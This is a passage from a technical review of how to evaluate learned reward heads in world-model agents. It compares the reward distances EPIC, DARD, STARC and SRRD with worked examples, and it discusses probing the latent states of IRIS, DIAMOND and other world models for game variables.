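C(R)(s, a, s′) = [g(s, a) − ḡ(s)] + γ[ḡ(s′) − m]

where m is now the average of ḡ over states. The head can evaluate any action in any latent state, so this creates no impossible inputs. But the true rewards of the actions the agent didn't take require a resettable simulator or the environment's reward code.

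Heads that read two consecutive states are harder to test, because the canonical form pairs each state with an independently drawn successor. Most such pairs are impossible transitions, such as jumps across the maze in PointMaze. The problem is worse with recurrent latent states, because the second state also encodes the steps before it. If it encodes a different room from the one in the first latent state, the environment has no reward for the pair.

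Gleave and colleagues measured the effect of independent pairing on PointMaze by also using it for the coverage distribution. The regression reward's distance rose from 0.036 to 0.13 and the preference reward's from 0.069 to 0.15, but the order of the learned rewards stayed the same. The added distance reflects errors on transitions that no policy can make.

Impossible pairs can occasionally reveal a real fault. For example, Michaud and colleagues' CoinFlipGoal network appeared to predict reward whenever the image after a move showed no goal. If an image of a goal in the top left is paired with an image of the agent covering a goal in the bottom right, the correct rule gives 0, because the agent isn't on the first image's goal, but the network's apparent rule gives 1. The pair works as a counterfactual test only because someone can apply the correct rule to it, and there is usually no such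 rule for latent states.

### Errors that invariance hides

A head that halves every reward has an EPIC distance of 0 from the true reward. A policy that maximises only the predicted reward is still optimal, but the predicted returns are half as large as they should be, so a monitor that relied on them would be wrong.

The scale also affects behaviour when the agent has other sources of reward. Yu and colleagues describe a common way to encourage exploration by maximising a weighted sum of task reward and an intrinsic reward such as curiosity. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for task reward and 0.4 for intrinsic reward, and one state gives only a task reward of 1 while another gives only an intrinsic reward of 1. With correct task rewards, the agent prefers the first state by 0.6 to 0.4. If the head halves the task reward, the agent prefers the second by 0.4 to 0.3. The same can happen with a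 separate penalty for large actions or for uncertainty.

A constant error is harmless only if the task never ends. Suppose leaving a maze gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while wandering gives 0. If a head adds 5 to every reward, leaving at once returns 6 and wandering forever returns 50 at γ = 0.9. The agent will never leave, but the EPIC distance is still 0. Adding a constant counts as potential shaping, which preserves the optimal policy, only if the finished episode keeps its potential of −50. An agent that counts no reward after the end sets that potential to 0 instead.

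Shaping has a similar problem in short imagined rollouts. After h steps, the shaping terms add up to γʰΦ(s_h) − Φ(s₀). All plans from the same starting state share Φ(s₀), but they can end in states with different potentials. At DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, about 95% of the final state's potential remains after 16 steps, and it takes more than 1,500 steps for that share to fall below 1%. With a planner like Talvitie's, which adds up predicted rewards over 20 steps at γ = 0.9, 12% of the potential would remain.

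An accurate critic removes the remainder. Shaping lowers the true value of every state by its potential, so a critic that has learned the shaped values adds γʰ[V(s_h) − Φ(s_h)] at the end of the rollout, and the potentials cancel. Suppose one plan earns a reward of 1 on its first step, while another earns no reward and ends three steps later in a state with potential 2. All other potentials are 0, neither plan earns anything afterwards, and γ = 0.9.

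| Plan | True return | Shaped return, no critic | Shaped return, accurate critic | Shaped return, critic that ignores shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the high-potential state | 0 | 1.46 | 0 | 1.46 |

The planner chooses the worthless plan if it has no critic or if its critic learned values from unshaped rewards. So if a head starts to add a shaping term during training, the agent may pursue states with high potential until the critic has adjusted to the shaped rewards, even though the EPIC distance would stay at 0 throughout.

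## Reward distances that use dynamics or allow for missing transitions

EPIC pairs states at random, and most of these pairs are transitions the environment never makes. A learned reward has no training data for them, so its output there may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses the environment's dynamics to choose more realistic transitions. STARC, a later family of distances, bounds regret from above and below. SRRD (2025) is for datasets that contain few of the possible transitions.

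### How DARD stays close to real transitions

DARD's canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here, A is a random action, S′ is a state it could lead to from s, and S″ is a state it could lead to from s′. EPIC has the same four terms but draws these states from the whole dataset. Shaping still cancels in DARD, and like EPIC, it takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards.

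The last term can still contain impossible transitions, since its transitions go from a successor of s to a successor of s′. Suppose an agent moves along a line by at most 1 per step, and the transition being compared goes from 1 to 2. S′ then lies between 0 and 2 and S″ between 1 and 3, so the last term can include a jump from 0 to 3. With EPIC, a jump could start and end anywhere on the line.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in Bouncing Balls, where the agent must reach a goal among randomly moving balls, and in a version of Reacher with a bonus for reaching the target. They learned rewards from preferences and by regression on a shaped version of the true reward, then trained a policy on each learned reward. The table gives distances from the true reward, computed on transitions from a random policy and averaged over five runs.

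| Learned reward | DARD | DARD, learned dynamics | EPIC | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward earned 9.6 and 82.4, so both regression rewards were sound. EPIC still placed them far from the true reward, and in Reacher it placed the much worse preference reward closer. Impossible transitions seem to be the cause. A regression reward trained on randomly re-paired transitions like those EPIC uses had an EPIC distance of only 0.014 in Bouncing Balls and 0.027 in Reacher.

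DARD ranked the regression and preference rewards correctly, but the size of the distance is hard to interpret. In Reacher, the bad preference reward had a distance of 0.064 on the random policy's transitions, while the good regression reward had a distance of 0.184 on an expert's transitions. A threshold of 0.1 would have accepted the bad reward and rejected the good one.

DARD also did badly on the PointMaze task from the EPIC experiments. The regression reward's DARD distance was 0.195 on random transitions and 0.480 on expert ones, compared with 0.015 and 0.034 for EPIC. The agent moves so little in one step that neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, and subtracting their average leaves mostly noise. Making each step five times longer reduced DARD's distances to 0.016 and 0.048. Many control tasks have short steps and smooth rewards, so the same problem could easily affect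 measurements of a reward head.

### Canonicalise, normalise and measure

Skalse and colleagues define a STARC distance by three steps:

1. Convert each reward to a canonical form that removes shaping. The form must also remove any difference in how a reward is spread over the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average for each state and action stays the same.
2. Divide each canonical reward by its size, for example its root mean square. If it is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
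3. Measure the distance between the two results, for example as the root mean square of their difference.

One canonical form is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

S′ is a random next state after action a, and V(s) is the expected return from s under a fixed policy, calculated with the reward R. The result is the advantage of a, which is how much better it is to take a once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy from the start. The policy can be any policy, as long as it is the same for both rewards.

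Suppose the two-state environment from the EPIC example has two actions, one leading to each state. Arriving in state 1 gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.5. A random policy has a value of 1 in both states, so moving from state 0 to state 1 has a canonical value of 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 0.5. With the shaped reward, the same move has a reward of 2 and the policy's values are 1 in state 0 and −1 in state 1, so the canonical value is 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 0.5. Under both rewards, every move to state 1 has a canonical value of 0.5 and every move to state 0 has −0.5. Dividing by the root mean square of 0.5 turns these into 1 and −1, so the distance between the two rewards is 0. A reward for arriving in state 0 instead would reverse every sign and give the maximum distance of 2.

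### Upper and lower bounds on regret

Let J be the true return, Ĵ the return under the learned reward, and d the STARC distance between the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that each environment has a constant U such that

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d, whenever Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁)

This upper bound limits how much true return an agent can lose, as a share of the range of possible returns, when it changes from any policy π₁ to any policy π₂ that the learned reward rates at least as highly. EPIC's original bound compares only the policies that are optimal for each reward. The wider guarantee suits an agent in training, which usually moves between policies that are optimal for neither reward.

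The lower bound is that, for some constant L above 0, at least one pair of policies satisfies the same condition on Ĵ and loses at least L · (max J − min J) · d. A positive distance therefore means that the learned reward favours some harmful change of policy, but the agent may never make that change.

The head that predicts 3 instead of 1 in one rewarding state caused no regret in the earlier example, but it can cause a loss if the agent stops before fully optimising the learned reward. Suppose π₁ stays in an ordinary rewarding state, where it earns 10 and the head predicts 10. π₂ goes to the overrated state with probability 0.4 and otherwise to a worthless one, so the head predicts 12 for π₂ but π₂ earns 4. An agent that fully optimises the learned reward ends up in the overrated state and earns 10, while one that moves from π₁ to π₂ and stops there loses 6.

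The constants depend on the environment and the chosen STARC distance, but not on the two rewards. Any two distances that satisfy both bounds differ by at most constant factors. Like EPIC's bound, the theorems assume finitely many states and actions.

### How chance can hide a reversed preference

EPIC doesn't satisfy the upper bound in this form because it keeps reward differences that come from chance. To illustrate the idea of the proof, suppose that on every step a coin flip adds 100 or −100 to the reward whatever the agent does, and the agent's choice adds 1 or −1. A reward function predicts the coin's contribution exactly but reverses the effect of the choice. An agent that optimized this function would choose wrongly every time, yet the function's correlation with the true reward is 0.9998 and its EPIC distance is 0.01. DARD gives the same result. VAL averages over the coin flip, which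 leaves only the effect of the choice, so the STARC distance is 2.

EPIC doesn't satisfy the lower bound either. If only one action in one state gives any reward, a policy's rank depends on how often it takes that action. Two reward functions that differ in which outcome of that action gets more reward still rank all policies the same way, but EPIC assigns them a positive distance.

Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound for DARD, and Skalse and colleagues prove that it fails the lower bound in some environments. Their counterexample has three states that follow one another in a cycle whatever the agent does, and two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions. The counterexample relies on comparing the rewards on every pair of states. The problem wouldn't arise with recorded data, because every term of the canonical form is 0 on the three transitions that can occur. Impossible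 jumps in the last term, like the one from 0 to 3, are still a concern.

In the experiment on random rewards, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used VAL and the same kind of normalisation. Using absolute instead of squared differences raised the last correlation to 0.873. VAL beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 combinations of normalisation and distance measure. The experiment measured regret only between optimal policies, so it didn't test the wider guarantee.

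Estimates from samples were much less accurate. In Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the exact distance is 0. A reward with a second, weaker target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negated reward 1.71. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but someone who saw only the 0.90 might wrongly reject the shaped copy. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise inflated the estimates because the calculation adds up absolute values. Measuring a shaped copy of the true reward first would show what distance to expect from noise alone.

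### When the data contain few transitions

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, study reward distances when rewards are available only for recorded transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions.

The usual sampled version of EPIC divides each sum of rewards by the number of transitions the average is meant to cover, including those missing from the data. Suppose shaping lowers every reward for leaving a state by 10, and the average is meant to cover eight next states. If the data contain only two of them, shaping contributes −20 to the sum and −2.5 to the average, so subtracting the average removes only a quarter of the shaping.

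Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated eight states with a constant reward of 1 and random shaping, where the canonical reward should always be 0. Over 1,000 simulations, its standard deviation was 0 with all transitions present, 2.84 with a third missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses averages that follow the recorded transitions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

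S₁ contains states that follow s′, and S₂ contains states that follow s without ending the episode. S₃ contains every starting state in the data, and S₄ contains the states that follow those in S₃. S₅ contains states that follow those in S₁, and S₆ contains states that follow those in S₂. The first four terms resemble DARD's, but the fourth averages over the whole dataset, so the potentials no longer cancel. The other four terms cancel the remaining potentials. Only the last two terms pair states that may not follow one another. Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that the data will usually contain some of the transitions those two terms need.

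The SRRD paper proves upper limits on the shaping that remains when transitions are missing, relative to the largest possible canonical reward. SRRD's limit is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. The proof assumes that only terms pairing unrelated states lack data, and that the largest possible canonical reward grows with the number of terms. SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, so the same amount of remaining shaping would give SRRD half the relative error. This could account for the whole difference between their limits.

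The first experiments compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself on 20 × 20 versions of Gridworld and Bouncing Balls. SRRD approached the correct distance of 0 with fewer transitions than the other measures. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, coverage stayed below 10%, and EPIC did almost as badly as a plain Pearson distance. However, the test never included two rewards that really differed, so a measure that always returned 0 would have scored best.

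A second experiment corrects for that. A classifier tried to identify which agent a reward came from by finding the most similar known rewards. With hand-written rewards in StarCraft II, it was right 76.5% of the time using SRRD, 69.5% using DARD and 67.4% using EPIC. Across 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 and better than DARD in 24. However, recognising an agent's reward is a different task from predicting regret. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret for SRRD, but it applies only to the policies that the two rewards induce.

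### What remains for a head that reads one latent state

None of the three papers applies its distance to a reward head that reads latent states. Wulfe and colleagues mention image-based environments only as future work. The canonical forms become much simpler for a Dreamer-style head, whose prediction g(s′) depends only on the next state. The table follows from the definitions and is not in the papers.

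| Distance | Canonical form of g(s′) |
|---|---|
| EPIC | g(s′) minus the average reward over all states |
| DARD | g(s′) minus the average reward one random action after s |
| SRRD | DARD's form, plus γ times the average reward one step after s′, minus a constant |
| STARC with VAL | The advantage of action a, with g as the reward |

DARD's impossible transitions cancel completely, but unlike EPIC it still needs the true rewards of the actions the agent didn't take.

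DARD can also miss an overestimate that covers a whole area. Suppose the head predicts 2 everywhere in a room where the true reward is 0. For a step well inside the room, the head also predicts 2 for all the alternatives, so the canonical reward is 0 for both the predicted and the true reward. Under DARD, the error appears only near the doorway. VAL's values would also reflect it further into the room, because the agent would lose false rewards by leaving.

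SRRD adds little on a typical replay buffer. A latent state with a memory of earlier steps rarely occurs twice, so the data contain only one successor for each state. The average reward after s is then g(s′), which cancels the first term and leaves only the next reward, multiplied by γ, minus a constant. SRRD therefore becomes an ordinary correlation between predicted and true rewards, shifted by one step. With only these recorded successors, DARD's canonical form would be 0 everywhere, so its correlation would be undefined.

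### Whose dynamics to use

With a resettable simulator, one can save a state, try each action and record both the new observation and the true reward. This is the best choice, but it can take many simulator steps. With the numbers Wulfe and colleagues used in Bouncing Balls, trying 64 actions after each of 100,000 transitions would take 6.4 million steps.

The agent's own world model can generate next states with little compute, but it can't supply their true rewards, so it is mainly useful for comparing two learned rewards. If two rewards differ only by scale and shaping, their DARD distance is still 0 however bad the dynamics are, because the cancellation doesn't depend on them. For other pairs, errors in the model can distort the distance. Two rewards that agree on every real transition can look different if the model generates impossible states on which they disagree. The model can also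 leave out the states where two rewards disagree, which makes them look alike. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a learned driving model that never predicts collisions. Two rewards that differ only in how they score collisions could then look equivalent, unless the recorded data include some.

Similarly, in Reacher, the learned dynamics moved the arm too far, out of the area near the target where the reward was hardest to predict. On the expert's transitions, the regression reward's distance from the true reward fell from 0.184 to 0.143, and the preference reward's fell from 0.251 to 0.210. Both looked better because the model's predictions missed states where the rewards were wrong. A world model and a reward head trained on the same data may well be inaccurate in the same states.

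STARC's bounds apply to the environment whose dynamics the distance uses. If the distance uses the world model's dynamics, the bounds limit regret inside the world model, which may differ from regret in the real environment. VAL needs only samples of the dynamics, so one can run the fixed policy in the real environment and add up true and predicted rewards along the same steps. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that calculating values can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which reward distances are supposed to avoid. The objection matters less for an agent that already trains a critic, although VAL still needs new value estimates for the fixed policy.

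### Comparing two checkpoints after the encoder changes

Wulfe and colleagues suggest checking a retrained reward by measuring its distance from the previous version on that version's validation data. For a reward head, both checkpoints should score the same real transitions, each using its own encoder.

Suppose the first encoder represents a rewarding observation as +1 and an unrewarding one as −1, and its head outputs its input unchanged. After retraining, the encoder swaps the two values and the head negates its input. The two checkpoints still predict the same reward for every observation, so the distance between them should be 0. But running the new head on latent states saved from the old encoder reverses the sign of every prediction, which gives a Pearson distance of 1.

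Using different transitions for each checkpoint is no better. Pearson correlation needs both checkpoints' predictions for the same transition, and canonicalising each reward with its own world model would put a nonzero distance between even identical rewards if the models imagined different next states. Real observations can be passed through both encoders, whereas a latent state imagined by one checkpoint is meaningful only within that checkpoint.

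Even then, the old validation data can't reveal a new overestimate in states that only the new policy reaches.

### Finding the one overestimated state

In the 1,000-state example, the agent can reach any state in one step, so the average reward after a random action is the same everywhere. The canonical forms of DARD, SRRD and VAL with a random policy therefore all reduce to g(s′) minus a constant. DARD and SRRD give the same distance as EPIC, about 0.10, and STARC gives 0.21 on its scale from 0 to 2, even though the policy loses its entire return.

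STARC's upper bound still holds, because U can be large. A loss of the whole range at a distance of 0.21 means that U is at least 4.8 in this environment. With one false state in a million, the distance falls to about 0.007 and U must be at least 150. Without knowing U, one can't tell whether a distance is small enough.

The constant U is known for the STARC distance that normalises by the difference between the best and worst returns and then measures the largest difference in canonical reward. The paper's lemmas give U = 2/(1 − γ), or 20 here. The distance is about 0.105 whether the environment has a thousand states or a million, so the bound allows a loss of 2.1 times the range of returns. No policy can lose more than the range, so the bound guarantees nothing, which is the right result for this head. However, computing the distance requires checking every state and finding the best and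 worst policies for both rewards.

If a finite sample misses the false state, the estimated distance is 0 or close to it, because the head is exact everywhere else. DARD can sometimes do better when moves are local. Suppose four actions lead from s to four worthless states, one of which has the false reward of 2. The average predicted reward after s is then 0.5, so the canonical prediction for each of the other three moves is −0.5 instead of 0, even if the data contain only that move.

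The choice of policy in VAL makes a much larger difference. Skalse and colleagues used a random policy in their experiments, but their definition also allows the agent's learned policy. In the 1,000-state example, that policy goes straight to the false state, so its true value is 0 and its predicted value is 20 from every state. The true advantage is 1 for moving to a rewarding state and 0 for any other move. The predicted advantage is 0 for staying in the false state, −1 for moving to a rewarding state and −2 for moving to a worthless one. The table compares this head with the noisy one that caused no regret, and its last row uses the best policy for each head.

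| Distance | Noisy head, no regret | False state, all states checked | False state, sample misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, DARD or SRRD (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0 |
| STARC, random policy (0 to 2) | 0.32 | 0.21 | Under 0.01 |
| STARC, learned policy (0 to 2) | 0.10 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Only the last row ranks the heads correctly. Its result is the same with a million states, and it doesn't depend on whether the sample of states and actions includes the false state, because the learned policy visits that state during evaluation. This calculation covers one simple environment, and noise like that in the Reacher estimates could obscure the difference.

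The calculation also has to keep the average advantage. Skalse and colleagues suggest the Pearson distance as a convenient way to estimate the last two steps, but it subtracts the average from each canonical reward. Subtracting it here would remove the warning and give the same result as the random policy.

Measuring the policy's value requires running the policy in the real environment, and those runs would also reveal a return gap of 20. The distance's advantage is that it ignores harmless gaps, such as one caused by adding a constant to every reward. Neither measure would detect a false reward in a state that exists only in imagined rollouts, because the real runs would never reach that state.

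## Probing the latent states of IRIS and DIAMOND for game variables

Event-level errors, return gaps and reward distances are computed from a reward head's output, so they don't show whether the latent state contains the information the head needs. If a reward depends on food on a spoon and the latent state omits the food, no head can predict that reward from it. A probe can test for such omissions by trying to predict a known variable, such as a ball's position, from the latent states of a frozen network.

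### How to train and score a probe

1. Run the network on recorded observations. Save each latent state along with the variable's true value, which usually comes from the simulator.
2. Train the probe to predict the variable from the latent state. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the state's components, while a nonlinear one is usually a small neural network.
3. Score the probe on held-out episodes. Holding out random frames is less strict, because a test frame may be nearly identical to its neighbours in the training data.

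The usual score for a numerical variable y with average ȳ and predictions ŷ is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average. If the variable has a variance of 100 and the probe's mean squared error is 15, R² is 0.85. R² is negative if the probe does worse than predicting the average, which often happens when it has overfitted its training data.

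A probe can score highly because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the network encodes the variable. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) therefore adds a control task that a probe can learn only by memorising. For Breakout, one could assign a random number to each horizontal position of the ball and train the same kind of probe to predict those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 92% accuracy on the real task and 80% on the control has a selectivity of 12 points. A probe with 90% and 40% has a selectivity of 50 points, so its result is better evidence that the network encodes the variable.

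Another control is to shuffle the labels, which checks that the procedure doesn't produce high scores when the labels are unrelated to the latent states. Probing an untrained network shows how much information the architecture preserves without learning, and probing the raw input shows how much can be read directly from the image.

### Ball, paddle and score in Breakout

Zhang (2026) probed two world models for Atari games in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise in steps, using a network that narrows to a bottleneck and widens again. Zhang used 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong, read the true values of the game variables from the game's memory, and trained linear and small nonlinear probes on every layer. Zhang trained each probe on four fifths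 of the frames and scored it on the rest, repeating this five times. The table gives the best layer's average R² for Breakout.

| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
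| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The perfect results for the score show very little about either model, because raw pixels give an R² of 0.9998. The score is on the screen, so any encoding that preserves the image will preserve it, and the same is true of the paddle.

The ball's horizontal position is more informative because the probe on raw pixels did so badly, scoring −1.31. The frame contains the ball, but the ball covers only a pixel or two out of thousands, and a linear probe with that many inputs can easily overfit. IRIS makes the position easier for a linear probe to read. Most of the improvement comes from the tokenizer, which already reaches 0.83 before any prediction, and the transformer adds only 0.02.

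The random model's scores are surprisingly low. An untrained network usually preserves much of the image, so it should do well on the paddle and the score, as raw pixels did. Zhang doesn't say how the random model was built, which policy collected the frames, or whether frames from one episode could appear in both the training and test data.

Results can depend as much on the type of probe as on the network. At one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position, while a nonlinear probe scored 0.91. With only linear probes, a researcher might have concluded that this layer no longer encoded the ball's position. Zhang calls the difference between nonlinear and linear scores a "selectivity gap", which is unrelated to selectivity on a control task.

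### What determines the next reward

Breakout gives a reward when the ball breaks a brick. The next reward therefore depends on the ball's position, direction and speed, and on whether a brick remains in its path. The paddle usually matters only for later rewards.

Zhang probed the ball's position but not its velocity or the bricks. Labels for the bricks were available. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah et al., 2019), which Zhang cites for reading game memory, lists 35 variables for Breakout, 31 of them in a category that includes whether each brick still exists. Zhang could also have calculated the velocity from the ball's positions in consecutive frames.

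The ball's vertical position matters most for reward timing, and both models had their lowest scores on it. An R² of 0.58 leaves a typical error of √0.42, or about 65%, of its standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 40 screen pixels, the typical error is 26 pixels, while a row of bricks is 6 pixels high. A reward head that estimated the ball's height with that much error could not detect when the ball reaches a brick. The head may extract the height more accurately than the probe did, but the probe results provide no evidence that it can.

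The current score is the sum of past rewards, so knowing it isn't enough to predict when the next reward will arrive. Even the change in a decoded score can be too inaccurate to identify a reward. If scores have a standard deviation of 100, an R² of 0.9998 still leaves a typical error of 1.4 points, more than the one point that the lowest-value bricks are worth. A reward head may not need to decode the score, though. Michaud and colleagues point out that their Seaquest network could predict reward by detecting a change in the score's pixels.

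The Pong probes test variables that are more relevant to predicting reward. A player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle, and Zhang probed the ball's position and both paddles. Linear probes scored 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Zhang again did not probe velocity.

### Shifting hidden states along a probe's direction

A linear probe's weights define a direction in latent space along which its prediction rises fastest. Zhang shifted the hidden states in IRIS's fifth layer along these directions:

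h′ = h + αŵ

Here h is the original state, ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the shift. Zhang then measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the shift. The correlation between α and this divergence was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations to make predictions.

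The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion. A larger shift along almost any direction that affects the output will change the output more. For small shifts in a smooth network, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift. The correlation between evenly spaced numbers starting at zero and their squares is about 0.97, so a random direction could easily produce the reported result.

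At a shift of 40, the divergence was 0.033 along the paddle's direction and 0.002 along the ball's, so the paddle's direction clearly affects the output more. Zhang's paper doesn't report the obvious control, which is to shift the same states by the same amount in random directions and compare the size of the changes. Without it, we can't tell whether 0.002 is more than a random shift of that size would cause.

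The measure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change, so a shift meant to move the ball to the right would count as a success if it blurred the paddle instead. None of these tests involved predicted reward. In DIAMOND, a separate network predicts reward from the generated frames, so even a strong effect inside the frame generator wouldn't show what the reward predictor depends on.

Liu and Chen (2026) used a much stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their world model simulates two colliding objects with a hidden state of 192 numbers. They edited the hidden state once, to match a requested change in one object's velocity, and let the model run for 12 more steps without further observations. To pass, the rollout had to follow the trajectory the simulator produced after the same change, and had to be distinguishable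 from rollouts with no edit, a random edit or an edit meant for a different target. Velocity edits confined to four directions in the hidden state passed. Position edits failed the controls, which shows that the controls can reject an edit.

For a reward head, the equivalent test would shift the latent state along the direction for a brick's presence and check whether predicted reward changes by the right amount. Predicted reward should change more than it does for shifts in random directions, and it should stay the same for shifts along variables that don't affect reward. The shifted states must also stay close to ones the encoder produces.

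### Decodability under different policies

A probe's score depends on the states in its test data, so it can change when the policy changes even if the network doesn't. Anand and colleagues probed several encoders on frames from a random agent and on frames from an agent trained for 50 million steps. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect probe. The table gives the results for Breakout.

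| Encoder | Random agent's frames | Trained agent's frames |
|---|---|---|
| None, always guessing the most common value | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Untrained network | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| ST-DIM, their own method | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Network trained on the labels | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The untrained network learned from neither set of frames, so its drop must come from the frames and the variables themselves. A random agent breaks few bricks, so most brick variables hardly vary. A trained agent clears many more, so the probe has to decode a more varied wall. Anand and colleagues also left out variables that varied too little, so the two columns may not average over exactly the same variables.

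Probe scores can rise or fall when the frames come from a trained agent. In Seaquest, the untrained network's score rose from 0.57 to 0.64 on the trained agent's frames, and ST-DIM's rose from 0.67 to 0.75. A probe score from an old replay buffer is therefore weak evidence of how well the current policy's states encode a variable.

R² can also mislead because it divides the probe's mean squared error by the variable's variance. Suppose that error is always 15. R² is 0.85 if the variable has a variance of 100, but only 0.25 if a better policy reduces the variance to 20. Reporting the error in physical units as well shows whether the probe became less accurate.

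Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, report errors in physical units. They probed DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a world model trained without rewards from *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026). The tasks were pendulum swing-up, cart-pole swing-up and Reacher. Their probing data came from a random policy and an expert policy, and they held out whole episodes. The paper doesn't report errors separately for the two policies, so it doesn't show whether decodability differs between them.

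The probes read position more accurately than velocity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider divided each error by that of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. Position errors were between 0% and 7% of the control's in most conditions, and velocity errors were between 3% and 22%. Velocity errors were much higher for models trained on images than for models trained on the simulator's state. When the image-based versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM received one frame of the cart task instead of three, the velocity error rose from about 10% to 130%. A single frame doesn't show motion, so the probe correctly detected that velocity was missing from the latent state.

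Their models also predicted velocity less accurately when the cart or pole moved fastest. A policy that spends more time in those states would therefore get less accurate predictions from the same model.

### Good probe scores on encoded states

Probes usually test encoded states, but the reward head also has to work on imagined ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider illustrate the difference with a planner that uses the real simulator as its model of the cart task. They left the encoding exact and added noise to the model's transitions. The probes' R² stayed at 1, but the planner's return fell as the noise increased.

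One can test imagined states by training a probe on encoded states, applying it to an imagined rollout, and comparing its output with the true variable after the same actions in the real environment. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did this for image-based models on the cart task, the decoded pole angle diverged from the real trajectory within 30 steps for all three kinds of model. The imagined rollout may have drifted from the real one, or the imagined states may encode the angle in a form the probe didn't learn. Training a second probe directly on imagined states, with the real variables as targets, would help separate the two explanations.

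### Adding the probe's error to the training loss

If a probe finds that a variable is missing, one remedy is to train the world model to include it. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, tried this in a version of Flappy Bird, where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes. The network received 180 distance measurements instead of images. Its training loss was

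L = L_pred + λ · (mean squared error of the probes)

L_pred is the ordinary loss for predicting the next observation and the end of the episode. The probes estimate the bird's height, vertical velocity and rotation from the network's hidden state. Zahorodnii compared λ = 64 with λ = 0, where the probes' errors do not affect training.

The extra loss made those three variables easier to decode, as expected, and lowered L_pred. It even made other variables easier to decode, though the loss didn't include them. Without it, those other variables could be decoded no better from the trained network's hidden state than from an untrained network's.

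Zahorodnii then cut the model off from the environment and measured how fast its predictions drifted from the real observations. The test used 2,000 rollouts from the trained policy that had collected the training data and 2,000 from a random policy. The extra loss reduced drift under both policies, but only while the bird flew between pipes. It made no difference near the first pair of pipes.

This matters for reward because the game gives a reward for passing a pair of pipes, which means the drift didn't improve around the first rewarded event. The experiment left rewards out, so it can't show whether a reward head would have benefited. A probe used in training is also no longer an independent test. The network has been trained to make it accurate, so its score will be high whether or not the rest of the agent uses the variable.

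### What a probe can establish about a reward head

If the latent state lacks a variable that determines reward, no amount of training on those states can make the reward head right in every case. But a low probe score doesn't prove that the variable is absent, as DIAMOND's later layer showed. A nonlinear probe, or one that reads several consecutive states, may find a variable that a linear probe missed.

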